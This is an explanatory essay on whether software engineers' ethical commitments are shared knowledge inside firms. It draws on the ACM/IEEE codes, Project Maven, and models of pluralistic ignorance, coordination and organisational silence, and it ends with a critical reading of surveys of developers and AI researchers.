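# Ethical commitments among software engineers and whether they are shared knowledge inside technology firms

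## Engineers' ethical codes and the terms needed to study them

Software engineers, including software developers and machine-learning researchers, build and maintain the programs that banks, hospitals, armies and social networks run on. Many of them hold ethical commitments, which are standards of conduct that an engineer accepts and says should govern the work, whether or not a professional code states them. One example is a rule never to collect data without consent. Professional societies have published such standards for decades. It is much less clear what happens to these commitments inside a firm, where an engineer who objects to a task often doesn't know how colleagues and managers see it when deciding whether to speak up.

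Laura Nolan was in that position in late 2017, when she led a team responsible for part of Google's cloud infrastructure. In an interview with Mozilla's Internet Health Report (2022), she described a meeting in San Francisco at which another technical lead told her that her team would have to help with a very big upcoming project. Google would build air-gapped data centres, which have no connection to outside networks, to process classified information. She asked why the company would take on something so complex and expensive. The answer was Project Maven, a US military project to analyse drone surveillance footage with AI. Nolan thought this was wrong. She could not discuss it with anyone outside Google, and colleagues inside told her that it could not be happening. At the end of that meeting, she could not tell from what she had heard whether the engineers on her own team would object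 too.

Part of the difficulty was compartmentalisation, a division of work and information that keeps people from seeing what the whole is for. Nolan remarked that a developer can work on one piece of a system without knowing how the pieces fit together. She took her concerns to nearly every senior person she could reach, and others turned out to share them. Concern spread after Liz Fong-Jones, another Google engineer, wrote about Maven in an internal blog post, according to an account on the AI Now Institute's website. Nine engineers refused to build an air-gap feature, and BNN Bloomberg (2018) reported that Google's top technical executive, Urs Hölzle, agreed to postpone it. Fortune (2018) reported that more than 3,000 employees had signed a petition against the project by April 2018, and that about a dozen were resigning over it in May. Nolan also left that year. By then, an engineer at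 Google could know that thousands of colleagues objected, which nobody could have known when Nolan first heard of the project.

### What the codes require

Two professional societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, wrote the standards that bear most directly on such a case. Their joint code for software engineers dates from 1998. The order of its eight principles matters. An earlier draft listed the product first, but the drafters moved the public to the top. *Software Engineering Code of Ethics Is Approved*, published in Communications of the ACM, described the obligation to the public as the "final arbiter" in all decisions.

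The full text, published as the IEEE Computer Society's *Code of Ethics*, contains several duties to report. Under clause 1.04, engineers should disclose to appropriate persons or authorities any danger to users, the public or the environment that they reasonably believe comes from software. Clause 2.07 adds a duty to report "significant issues of social concern" to the employer or client. When somebody violates the code, the engineer should first raise the matter with the people involved, and should turn to the authorities if talking to them is clearly impossible, counter-productive or dangerous (6.12 and 6.13). Managers, in turn, should not ask an engineer to do anything inconsistent with the code (5.11) or punish anyone for expressing ethical concerns about a project (5.12). Clause 5.12 rules out retaliation, which means harming someone at work because they raised a concern.

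Under clause 6.09, engineers should make sure that clients, employers and supervisors know of their commitment to the code and of what follows from it. An engineer who took this literally would tell a new manager, before any dispute arose, which requests they would refuse. The duties towards colleagues are looser. Engineers should encourage them to follow the code (7.01) and give their concerns a fair hearing (7.05).

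ACM also has a general code for everyone who works in computing. Its council adopted the present version on 22 June 2018, replacing one from 1992. Under principle 1.2 of the ACM (2018) code, computing professionals must report any signs of risk in a system that might result in harm, and if leaders do not act, it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle. Because capricious or misguided reports can themselves do harm, professionals should first assess the situation carefully. They should keep information confidential unless it is evidence that someone has broken the law, the organisation's rules or the code, in which case they should disclose it only to appropriate authorities (1.7). The duty to report breaches of the code to ACM is mildly worded, since a member who recognises one should "consider" reporting it (4.2).

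Both codes therefore rank the public good above the employer's interest, and both leave the engineer to judge when a danger is serious enough to report and who the appropriate authority is. Gogoll, Zuber and colleagues (2020), in *Ethics in the Software Development Process*, argued that such codes leave too much open to guide particular decisions. An engineer who consults one may pick whichever value suits a choice already made, or fall back on gut feeling. They also pointed out that management usually decides whether to build a product before developers see it. In their example, the developers of a robot that cares for elderly people can choose a design that stores no video of the patient, but they have little say in whether the company should make such robots. Nolan's team was in a similar position with Maven.

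The drafters might reply that both texts warn that the code is not an algorithm. A code may also help in an argument that it cannot settle. Scientific American's *Computer Programmers Get New Tech Ethics Code* quoted one young programmer's reaction to the 2018 text, "Now I know what to tell my boss". But the one experiment on software developers that Gogoll and colleagues cited found that codes had no effect on their decisions.

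### Why the codes bind weakly

An engineer who ignores either code risks little. Under the procedures in place in August 2022, ACM enforced its code only against its own members. It could send a letter of admonishment, ban a member from attending conferences or publishing in ACM venues, or suspend or expel them. None of these sanctions affected a member's job. Expulsion also seems to be rare. In Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018), Don Gotterbarn, who chaired the task forces behind both codes, recalled that ACM had disciplined or expelled some members under the 1992 version, but that "it didn't happen a lot". He preferred to talk with people about how to repair the harm.

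Engineers can write software without joining ACM, and the many who never join fall outside this procedure. Most software engineers also hold no licence that a regulator could take away. American engineering bodies tried to create one, and in 2013 the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) introduced a professional exam in software engineering. It had attracted 81 candidates over five sittings when the council decided to end it after April 2019. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) noted that the IEEE Computer Society, co-author of the joint code, had helped to develop the exam. The low numbers are poor evidence that software engineers do not care about professional standards. IEEE-USA explained that candidates first had to pass a general engineering exam for which many competent software engineers lacked the background, and those who could pass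 it could still get a licence through the computer engineering exam.

In the United States, an engineer who takes responsibility for the design of a public bridge needs a state licence, and a doctor needs a licence to practise at all. ENR describes the professional exam, which civil engineers sit in one of five specialisms, as a key step towards the engineering licence. Regulators in both fields can revoke a licence. Licensing also makes a commitment visible. When a licensed engineer refuses to approve a drawing, the manager can see what the engineer stands to lose and can expect the next licensed engineer to face the same risk. By contrast, a software engineer who cites the ACM code may be talking to a manager who has never read it and has no reason to expect the rest of the team to take the same position.

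### Terms for what people know about one another

Suppose a manager asks a team of six developers to keep recording users' locations after the users turn tracking off. A first-order belief is what a person thinks is right or true, such as the belief of Ana, one of the developers, that the recording is wrong. A second-order belief is what a person thinks other people think, such as Ana's belief that her colleague Ben sees no harm in it. Ana and Ben may each be wrong about what the other thinks.

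A group has mutual knowledge of something when everyone in the group knows it, even if they do not know that the others know it. If a team lead tells each of six developers in private that all six object, then all six know it, but each may suppose that nobody else has heard. Common knowledge also requires that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Logicians write E*p* for "everyone in the group knows *p*", so mutual knowledge requires only E*p*, while common knowledge requires E*p*, EE*p*, EEE*p* and so on. An ordinary meeting can produce common knowledge. If the lead announces to all six together that they all object, each developer hears the news and sees the others hear it.

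In everyday speech "shared knowledge" covers both conditions. The difference matters to anyone who would refuse a task only if others did too. They need to know that the others object, and that the others know they would not be alone. Models of silence describe this problem more exactly. The difference also matters for the codes, because publishing a text does not make its contents common knowledge within a team. The joint code's drafters meant it to teach engineers what their peers "expect of each other", but even team members who had all read it together might not know which of them accepted it.

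Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group hold a view and wrongly believe that most others do not. The six developers would be an example if five of them thought the recording wrong and each of the five believed that the rest were content with it. If Ana alone objects and thinks she is alone, she is right, so this is not pluralistic ignorance. Nor is it pluralistic ignorance if she has no idea what the others think, though that uncertainty may keep her quiet just as effectively. The colleagues who told Nolan that Google could not be analysing drone footage are not an example either, because they lacked a fact about the project and were not hiding an opinion of it.

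Organisational silence occurs when many people in an organisation withhold their concerns about problems. For example, all six developers complain about the recording at home, but none of them mentions it at the weekly review. The term describes this behaviour whatever its cause. Pluralistic ignorance could produce the silence, and so could fear of retaliation among people who know that their colleagues agree with them. Researchers who study software projects have examined a narrower form, the mum effect, which is people's reluctance to pass on bad news. A tester shows the mum effect by reporting to management that a release is on schedule despite knowing that it will be late.

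Whistleblowing occurs when a member of an organisation reports wrongdoing to someone who may be able to act on it. The report is internal if Ana takes the matter to her company's privacy office and external if she takes it to a regulator or a journalist. Nolan's conversations with senior staff come close to internal whistleblowing, although people at Google disagreed about whether Maven was wrong at all.

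### Three questions to keep apart

These terms distinguish what engineers privately believe, what they think their colleagues believe, and what they do. Evidence of one is not evidence of the others, and the text of a code shows none of them because it records only what the societies' leaders approved.

Miklian and Hoelscher (2025), in *A New Digital Divide?*, surveyed 421 software developers in and around Silicon Valley in mid-2024. They found that 78 per cent agreed that technology creators can deliver products that unintentionally undermine democratic ideals such as civil liberties or fair elections. This is evidence about private belief, but respondents tend to give answers that make them look good (social desirability bias), and some may hold back for other reasons. Only 11 per cent of developers in large firms thought that their product was doing society net harm, against 38 per cent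 in small start-ups, and Miklian and Hoelscher wondered whether staff of large firms were just more cautious about admitting it. Even if the 78 per cent figure is exactly right, it does not measure how many of their colleagues these developers think agree with them, or how many of them ever raised the matter at work.

Conduct is an equally poor guide to belief. In an essay for freeCodeCamp, the programmer Bill Sourour recalled a website he built in 2000 at a marketing firm in Toronto. The site was made to look like a source of general information, and it offered teenage girls a quiz that recommended the client's drug to everyone except those who were allergic to it or already taking it. Sourour built the quiz without complaint and later wrote that he "didn't think much of it at the time". Later the client invited the team to dinner. That day a colleague emailed him a news report about a girl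 who had taken the drug and killed herself. The colleague did not come to the dinner, but Sourour went, said nothing about the report, and resigned not long afterwards. An observer could not have told his two silences apart, though he had an objection only the second time. The colleague's absence may have been a protest, but the others at the dinner could not be sure.

Signatures are a similarly limited measure of staff opinion. The Maven petition shows what some 3,000 people were willing to sign. Nolan recalled that some employees supported the project, and others who did not sign may never have heard of it, or may have objected and kept quiet, but a signature count doesn't distinguish between these groups. The company's response doesn't measure staff opinion either. Google let the Maven contract lapse after the protests of 2018, but Fortune (2026) reported that the company pushed through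 a later Pentagon deal despite strong opposition from employees.

To detect pluralistic ignorance among engineers, researchers have to ask them both what they believe and what they think their colleagues believe. Pluralistic ignorance would appear as a gap between the engineers' guesses about their colleagues and what those colleagues report about themselves.

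## Why people who share a commitment may not act on it

Suppose a manager asks ten engineers to build a feature that eight of them think is wrong. Each of the eight would refuse, but only if at least four others did too, because a manager can punish one person far more easily than five. Each has seven colleagues who also object, which is enough for a refusal, but believes that only two do. So all eight build the feature.

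In *Convention*, the philosopher David Lewis analysed situations of this kind as coordination problems, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. In one of his examples, taken from Rousseau, hunters who stay together can catch a stag, which feeds each of them better than the rabbits he could catch alone. If even one hunter leaves to chase a rabbit, the stag escapes, so each should stay only if he expects all the others to stay. Lewis defined an equilibrium as a combination of choices in which nobody could have done better by changing only their own choice. The hunt has two equilibria, one in which everyone hunts the stag and one in which everyone catches rabbits. All the hunters would prefer the stag, but when everyone is catching rabbits, no hunter can get it by switching alone. For the eight engineers, building the feature corresponds to catching rabbits.

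*Rational Ritual* (Chwe, 2001) distinguishes coordination problems, in which each person wants to act if enough others will, from free-rider problems, in which each person prefers to leave the effort to others no matter what the others do. An engineer who learns that seven colleagues object might decide that they can manage without her, which would make her less likely to refuse. Learning about their objections can make her more likely to refuse only if she wants to do so once enough others will.

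### How a majority can take itself for a minority

The social psychologist Floyd Allport wrote in 1924 of an "illusion of universality of opinions", which he and his student Daniel Katz later named pluralistic ignorance. The review *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023) describes an early example from Katz's survey of college students. Most white fraternity members said they had no objection to admitting racial minorities, but they believed they were in the minority and consistently voted for exclusion. In a 1972 survey that Chwe cited, 15 per cent of white Americans favoured racial segregation, but 72 per cent believed that most white people in their area did.

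People can make this mistake even in the same room. The review describes work by Miller and McFarland on students who don't understand a lecture. They keep their hands down for fear of asking a stupid question, but assume the other students keep theirs down because they understand. Developers at a design review could make the same mistake, each keeping quiet to avoid looking difficult and assuming the others are quiet because they approve.

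In a large firm, an engineer can't observe everyone and has to judge what others think from the most visible colleagues, who may be more or less committed than the rest. Students at Vassar, a liberal American college, overestimated how liberal their peers were, and the researcher who found this attributed it to a vocal minority of very liberal students and staff. Engineers at a firm with a few outspoken activists might likewise overestimate how many colleagues object to a project. Miller and Prentice, whose work the review draws on, argued that pluralistic ignorance may also keep a group's norms in place after its members' private attitudes have changed, because the members don't recognise that the others have changed too.

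People tend to assume that others resemble them, which psychologists call the false consensus effect, so engineers who object will probably give higher estimates of how many colleagues object than engineers who don't. Both groups may still guess too low, so a correlation between engineers' own views and their estimates is not evidence against pluralistic ignorance.

The economist Timur Kuran argued in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) that people who come to dislike their government hide their wish for change as long as the opposition seems weak. He called this preference falsification. An engineer who publicly approves a feature she privately thinks is wrong is doing the same thing, and every colleague who hears her counts one more supporter. Because some of the visible support is pretence, it can collapse after a slight rise in the opposition's apparent size. In *Now out of Never*, about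 the 1989 revolutions in eastern Europe, Kuran added that people who hid their dislike of these governments misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of an uprising.

If engineers falsify their preferences, an open objection should sometimes spread through a firm fast enough to surprise even those who join it. But speed alone is weak evidence of falsification, because opposition can also grow quickly when people have only just learned of a project, as some of Nolan's colleagues had with Maven.

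### Telling the engineers privately and telling them together

Now suppose a researcher polls the ten engineers anonymously and privately tells each of them the result, which is that eight oppose building the feature. Ana, one of the eight, learns that seven colleagues agree with her, more than the four she needs. But she has no reason to think that anyone else received the message. As far as she can tell, her colleague Ben still believes, as she did that morning, that only two others object, so he will build the feature. She expects the same of the rest and builds it too. All eight reason this way, so nobody refuses.

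If the researcher reads out the result at a team meeting instead, Ana hears it, sees Ben hear it, and knows that he has seen her. All eight engineers can now refuse together, because each can expect the other seven to refuse. They can also all stay silent, because an engineer who expects nobody else to refuse will not refuse alone. No number in between is stable. If four or fewer refused, each would have too few companions and would back out. If five, six or seven refused, the remaining objectors would join them.

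The announcement therefore makes a joint refusal possible but does not guarantee it, as Chwe also found in the simpler case of two people. The eight still need a reason to expect one outcome rather than the other. Chwe quoted the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that a person can create a point of agreement by making "a dramatic suggestion". Ana might, for example, propose at the meeting that everyone who objects decline the task on Monday.

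The engineers have mutual knowledge after the private messages and common knowledge after the meeting. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) defines common knowledge mathematically. Its model lists every possible state of the world and, for each person, groups together the states that person cannot tell apart. A person knows *p* in a given state if *p* is true in every state in that state's group.

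Suppose all ten people receive a private message saying that eight of them object, and call this fact *p*. Everyone knows *p*, so E*p* is true. But for all Ana can tell, she alone received a message, in which case Ben does not know *p*. She therefore does not know that everyone knows *p*, so EE*p* is false. At the meeting, she knows Ben is informed because she watches him listen. Chwe pointed to a similar difference in email between blind copies and ordinary copies, which also show each recipient who else received the message. A petition with visible signatures also shows readers some of the other people who have seen it.

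Chwe calculated how doubt about another person can stop both from acting. Two co-workers are on a crowded bus when a friend on the pavement shouts an invitation to have a drink. Each values getting off together at 6, staying on the bus at 4 and getting off alone at 0. One of them is facing away and thinks it only half likely that the other is awake and has heard. Getting off is therefore worth at most ½ × 6 + ½ × 0 = 3 to that person, who stays on. The other expects this and stays on too, although both heard the shout and would have liked the drink. With these values, a person needs to be more than two-thirds sure that the other will get off before doing so. An engineer with similar preferences who had received a private message would need to be that sure that at least four others would refuse.

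Announcing something can change what people do even when everyone already knows it. *Common Knowledge* (2001), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates this with a puzzle. Two people at a barbecue have sauce on their faces, and each can see the other's face but not their own. Both therefore know that at least one person is messy. The cook announces this and says he will keep ringing a bell until anyone who is messy has wiped their face. At the first ring, neither moves. Each then reasons that the other would have wiped immediately if they had seen only clean faces, so their own face must be messy too. At the second ring, both wipe their faces. Without the announcement, neither could have learned anything from the other's hesitation.

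Nobody consciously works through endless levels of knowledge, and the encyclopedia also describes weaker conditions, such as common belief. An engineer may only need to be fairly confident that the others were paying attention.

Under Aumann's theorem, two people who start from the same prior probabilities must agree on how likely an event is if their current estimates are common knowledge. If two perfectly rational engineers openly continue to disagree about the chance that a feature will harm users, they must therefore have started from different prior probabilities. The theorem does not apply to engineers who agree about the chance of harm but disagree about whether taking that risk is wrong.

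### Thresholds and the first person to refuse

All eight engineers in the example need four companions, but real engineers would differ in how many they need. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) models such differences. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. It depends on what the person stands to gain and lose. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure, for example, to have higher thresholds for joining a strike than tenured teachers.

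Granovetter's best-known example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before they join, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the window still breaks, but nobody will join a lone rioter and the riot ends there. Granovetter imagined newspapers describing a crowd of radicals in the first case and a "demented troublemaker" among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds differ by only one person's threshold.

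Let F(*x*) be the proportion of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, and let *r*(*t*) be the proportion who have acted by time *t*. Then *r*(*t* + 1) = F(*r*(*t*)), and the process stops when F(*r*) = *r*. For the ten engineers, F(0) = 0 because none of them will go first, so nobody ever refuses, even if they all know exactly how many colleagues object. If the thresholds of the eight ran from 0 to 7 instead, the average would fall only from 4 to 3.5, but each refusal would prompt the next until all eight had refused.

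Chance also strongly affects whether people act. Granovetter considered crowds of 100 drawn at random from a city whose people had the same even spread of thresholds as his first crowd. In 37 per cent of such crowds nobody would have a threshold of 0, and about half would end with one rioter or none. Similarly, two firms could recruit from the same pool of engineers, and one might have a mass refusal while the other had none. A researcher would be wrong to infer from this that the first firm's engineers had stronger commitments.

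Chwe, in *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action*, argued that models of this kind overstate how fragile collective action is, because people can talk before they act and can anticipate one another. If all the thresholds in Granovetter's altered crowd were common knowledge, all 100 people could start at once, since each would have 99 companions.

Whether people act can depend on who talks to whom. In an example from *Rational Ritual*, each of four people will act only if at least three of the four do. If they form a square, in which each talks to two neighbours who do not talk to each other, everyone knows three people who are willing, counting themselves. But nobody knows what their neighbours have heard from the fourth person, so nobody acts. If three of the four all talk to one another, those three can act. Nolan's separate conversations with senior people at Google could have left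 many of them like the people in the square, each knowing that she objected but not who else had told her the same. Close groups have a drawback, however. Barbera and Jackson (2019) noted in *A Model of Protests, Revolution, and Information* that people tend to meet others with similar preferences, so they learn less from their contacts about everybody else.

### How a whole organisation falls silent

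The management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken (2000) proposed in *Organizational silence* that powerful forces in many organisations cause employees to withhold information about potential problems. In *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter version of the argument, they traced these forces to top managers' fear of negative feedback, especially from subordinates, and to unstated beliefs that many of these managers hold. Examples include the beliefs that employees are self-interested and untrustworthy, that management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of health.

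Managers who have a low opinion of their staff tend to centralise decisions, rarely ask for opinions and show annoyance at bad news. Employees talk to each other and conclude that speaking up is dangerous, futile or both. Morrison and Milliken called this shared perception a climate of silence. It may exaggerate the danger. If someone voices dissent and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion, colleagues may blame the dissent, whatever the real reason was, and repeat the story as a warning. The managers' low opinion can also become true, because employees who feel shut out become less committed.

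Morrison and Milliken expected silence to be more common in firms with many levels of hierarchy, long-standing top teams, or senior managers hired from outside. They also expected a climate of silence to be stronger where employees have more contact with each other. In Chwe's example, however, close contact helps people act together. Whether a tightly knit team of engineers speaks up may depend on whether its members tell each other that they object or that the last person who objected was punished.

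As evidence that silence is common, Morrison and Milliken reported that 85 per cent of the working MBA students they interviewed had at some time felt unable to raise a concern at work. Business students are not software engineers, and the concerns could have been about anything. The figure also does not show why the students felt unable to speak, and their reasons may have differed.

### Four explanations and what each predicts

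An engineer who would object to wrongdoing may say nothing because she fears retaliation, believes speaking up is futile, does not know her colleagues' views, or does not know about the wrongdoing. Knoll (2021), in *Silence in Organizations*, described research that separates silence out of fear from silence out of resignation, and excluded from the definition of silence people who say nothing because they lack knowledge. That excludes an engineer who does not know what a product is for. She still belongs in the comparison, because an outsider who sees that nobody complained cannot tell her from a colleague who knew.

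| Explanation | What quiet engineers would say in confidence | Who would be quietest | What would lead them to speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | They know of the problem and expect punishment for raising it | Staff with little job security | Protection, such as a channel that hides their names |
| Belief that speaking is futile | They know of the problem and expect managers to ignore them | Staff who have seen managers ignore earlier concerns | Evidence that managers acted on an earlier concern |
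| Ignorance of colleagues' views | They object, and guess that fewer colleagues object than really do | Staff who seldom hear colleagues' honest opinions | An open announcement of how many object |
| Ignorance of the wrongdoing | They do not know what the product does, or do not know the facts that make it wrong | Staff who see only one part of the system | Information about the whole system |

More than one of these explanations can be true at once, and fear is especially hard to separate from ignorance of colleagues' views. The eight engineers need four companions because they are afraid to refuse alone. An engineer who feared nothing would have a threshold of 0, so her colleagues' opinions would not affect her decision. Survey reports that engineers fear retaliation are therefore compatible with pluralistic ignorance, and announcing the true number could work by making them less afraid.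 Futility can also depend on numbers, if engineers think managers would ignore one complaint but not eight.

Fear and futility are easier to tell apart. Anonymity should help an engineer who fears punishment, but it gives her no reason to speak if she thinks nobody will act on her report. If engineers are silent because they don't know about the wrongdoing, they should start to object soon after they learn of it, even if their protection and what they know about colleagues stay the same. If they still say nothing, one of the other explanations must apply, or they do not mind the wrongdoing.

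### Silence among people who know each other's views

Engineers may know their colleagues' views perfectly well, which is the main objection to explaining their inaction by ignorance of those views. Morrison and Milliken began their shorter article with a chief executive who wears no clothes. All the employees can see this, and they talk about it behind closed doors, but "only the foolish or naïve" mention it in public. They know what their colleagues think and stay quiet because they expect trouble. Other engineers may sincerely tell a researcher that a feature is wrong but not care enough to risk an awkward meeting over it. In teams like these, nobody would learn anything useful from an announcement that eight of the ten members object.

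A survey for pluralistic ignorance could begin to test this. If engineers guess their colleagues' views accurately and still nobody speaks up, pluralistic ignorance is not the cause. But accurate guesses would not show that the engineers have common knowledge. After the private messages, Ana and her colleagues all knew the true number and still built the feature. To test for common knowledge, the researchers would also have to ask each engineer what number the others would guess.

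An experiment would be more decisive. Researchers could find teams in which most members privately object to a practice and randomly assign each team to one of four groups. The first group would receive no information. In the second, each member would privately learn how many teammates object. In the third, each team would hear that number together, along with a proposal to raise the matter with management on a certain day. The fourth would hear only the proposal, so that researchers could separate its effect from that of the number. If people spoke up after learning the number privately, they had been silent mainly because they misjudged their colleagues' views. If they spoke up only after hearing it together, they had also needed to know that their colleagues knew it.

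If the engineers believed the number but neither method had any effect, the objection would look right. The researchers could then offer the silent teams a channel that protected their identities. Frightened engineers should use it, but those who were indifferent or thought that speaking was futile would not. To tell these last two groups apart, the researchers would still have to ask those who stayed silent what they expected a report to achieve.

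## Surveys of what engineers value and say they would do

In the hypothetical examples so far, eight of ten engineers objected to a feature and would each refuse to build it if four others did. Surveys of real engineers can show whether such majorities exist, at least among respondents, and what respondents expect they would do. Far more respondents endorse general statements about ethics than say they would refuse a particular task.

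### Developers who would build the feature anyway

Miklian and Hoelscher surveyed 421 developers in and around Silicon Valley on both what they value and what they would do. About 80 per cent agreed that "software developers face ethical issues in their work", and over half had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company. Miklian and Hoelscher then asked the developers to imagine feeling pressure to restrict "certain human freedoms or liberties" in their work, such as through a request for a security feature that could help someone surveil citizens. Seventy-four per cent said they would still implement it, and the other 26 per cent said they would refuse or escalate the issue.

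The 80 per cent figure is weak evidence of commitment, because a developer can agree that ethical issues exist without having a view on how to settle any of them. Regret is better evidence because it implies that a project fell short of some standard the developer accepts, although the developer may have noticed this only after the launch. The last question is the only one about conduct, and it concerns an imaginary situation.

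IT Brew, a trade publication, described the 74 per cent as engineers who "would turn a blind eye". That may be unfair to some of them. One of the possible answers was "I would do it without significant objection", which suggests that developers could also choose to do it under protest. The full questionnaire is available only on request, so readers can't check from the paper how the answers were grouped. But the paper does report that over half of the staff at social media companies chose "without significant objection", a higher rate than among other developers. If the exact figure was 55 per cent, the rate in the whole sample must have been lower, and more than 19 of the 74 percentage points would be people who would object in some way but still build the feature.

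The 26 per cent is also a mixture, because it includes developers who would take the matter to someone more senior and might well build the feature if that person approved it. The share who would refuse outright is therefore probably smaller.

The example in the question is also a problem, because many ordinary security features, such as a log of where each user signs in from, could help someone surveil citizens. A developer who thinks such a log is justified breaks no commitment by building it. To find out how many developers would act against their own standards, the researchers would first have to ask each one whether they thought the feature was wrong.

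Miklian and Hoelscher concluded that developers rarely refuse tasks or blow the whistle. Their survey question can't establish this, because it asked respondents only to predict what they would do. Even so, a quarter predicted that they would refuse or escalate. The question, as they report it, also doesn't mention what colleagues would do. The eight engineers who each needed four others to join them would also have said that they would build the feature, because each believed that only two others objected. Some of the 74 per cent who gave that answer may be in the same position. Andrew Duca, the founder of a tax software company, told IT Brew that employees could rally colleagues who share their doubts about a project, to avoid looking like a "complainer".

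Compliance also varied by industry. Developers in enterprise software and education were more likely than others to say they would resist. Nearly 90 per cent of the social media staff said they had seen political or ideological bias "injected" into their firm's algorithms or content, yet they were among the most willing to build the feature. If these answers are accurate, ignorance of their employers' practices probably does not explain their willingness.

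### The margin of error and the people who did not answer

The standard error of a proportion *p* in a random sample of *n* people is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is about 0.021 when *p* = 0.74 and *n* = 421. The 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 4 percentage points. If the 421 had been a random sample of the area's developers, the true share who would say they'd build the feature would probably lie between 70 and 78 per cent.

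Miklian and Hoelscher called their results exploratory because the sample was not random. The margin of error covers only chance variation in sampling, not the possibility that people who answer a survey about ethics differ from people who ignore it. If developers who would refuse were twice as likely to respond as developers who would comply, 74 per cent compliance among the respondents would mean about 85 per cent among all developers. If compliant developers were more likely to respond, the true figure would be below 74 per cent. A sample of 42,100 people recruited in the same way would have a margin of error of less than half a point, but its result could be just as far from the true figure.

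### The same question with the word "unethical" in it

In January 2018, Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's technical questions, asked about ethics in its annual survey, which over 100,000 people took. Packt Hub reported that 58.5 per cent said they would refuse to write unethical code if asked, 4.8 per cent said they would write it, and 35.6 per cent said it depended on what it was.

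How reassuring this is depends on how one interprets the last group, who answered "it depends". Stack Overflow's *2018 developer survey results live* (2018) emphasised that "only tiny fractions" of developers would write unethical code, while Computer Weekly reported that around 40 per cent would consider it in certain circumstances. Both descriptions fit the same answers. A developer who says "it depends" might be thinking of a slightly misleading button, or might be willing to write almost anything for enough money.

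The difference between the 58.5 per cent who would refuse in 2018 and the 26 per cent who would refuse or escalate in 2024 does not show that commitment collapsed, because the two surveys put different questions to different groups. The 2018 question described the code as unethical, so anyone who said they would write it was admitting they would knowingly do wrong. The 2024 question described a request and left developers to judge it for themselves, as they would normally have to do with a manager's request. The 2018 survey was international and included hobbyists and students, and a student without an employer can promise to refuse without risking a job. According to Stack Overflow, about a quarter of the 2018 respondents were college or university students, and over half had no more than five years of professional experience.

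### AI researchers' worries and their rules of conduct

Surveys of AI researchers often include questions about risk, but the answers don't show what rules researchers accept for their own work. A researcher who worries a great deal about AI's effects on society may accept no rule about what she should build, and one who thinks the overall risks are small may still refuse weapons work on principle.

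*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 survey that came close to asking about a rule. The survey was sent to 3,030 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 (17 per cent) completed at least part of it. Fifty-eight per cent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, but only 6 per cent strongly opposed work on logistics algorithms for the military. Most of these researchers evidently objected more strongly to some military projects than to others, so a manager who knew only that a colleague "has concerns about military AI" could not predict which projects that colleague would turn down.

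Zhang and colleagues also asked what the researchers would do if their own organisation decided to work on such weapons. Thirty-one per cent said they would resign or threaten to resign, and 25 per cent said they would speak out publicly in the media or online. Even if everyone in the 31 per cent strongly opposed the weapons, they would be only a little over half of the strong opponents. The rest may still be sincere, because resignation and public protest are among the biggest sacrifices an employee can make, and someone unwilling to do either might still decline to join the project.

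The same respondents supported some rules for research itself, with 59 per cent favouring a review before publication for work with some chance of adverse impact. The review would apply to their own work too, but an institution would have to set it up, so supporting it in a survey doesn't commit anyone to acting alone.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) is by far the largest of the newer surveys, and is mostly about worries. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London emailed 99,516 people who had written AI-related papers. The team reported a response rate of 7.6 per cent, but the 4,260 responses it analysed amount to about 4 per cent of the people emailed. About 77 per cent of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so the results are weaker evidence about staff in technology firms.

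When AI researchers were asked what one thing most worried them about AI, 11 per cent named malicious use, 10 per cent misuse, 9 per cent misinformation and 7 per cent the effect on jobs. Only 3 per cent named existential risk, such as human extinction. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam read and classified the answers by hand and noted that few of those who worried about misuse gave specific cases. A researcher cannot tell from such a general worry which tasks to refuse.

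One question in the London survey did concern a definite standard. Forty-seven per cent of academic researchers and 43 per cent of those in industry said that AI companies should train their models only on text or images whose creators have given explicit permission. Industry researchers were nearly as likely as academics to favour a rule that would restrict their own employers. But O'Donovan and colleagues asked what companies should be allowed to do, and a researcher can want every company to ask permission while continuing to train on whatever her competitors use. Firms therefore face a coordination problem similar to the one between engineers on a team.

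Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10 per cent of those he contacted. Some 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. This doesn't contradict the 3 per cent in London, because people can think a risk deserves concern without putting it first. Agreeing also commits an expert to very little, since she can be concerned without changing anything about her work. Some 43 per cent agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. Since the two figures add up to 120 per cent, at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements, assuming that all of them answered both.

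Field warned that views in this area change so fast that results from a few years ago may no longer hold. The researchers surveyed in 2019 had not yet seen ChatGPT, and their answers on weapons are best treated as a record of their views at the time.

### How people can endorse a standard and expect to break it

Social desirability bias probably inflates the general endorsements, because it is easy to agree that developers face ethical issues and disagreeing would look odd. Its effect on the 74 per cent is harder to guess. If developers were ashamed to admit that they would help to restrict people's freedoms, some will have hidden it and the true figure is higher, but they had no reason to hide it if they saw carrying out a manager's request as ordinary professional behaviour.

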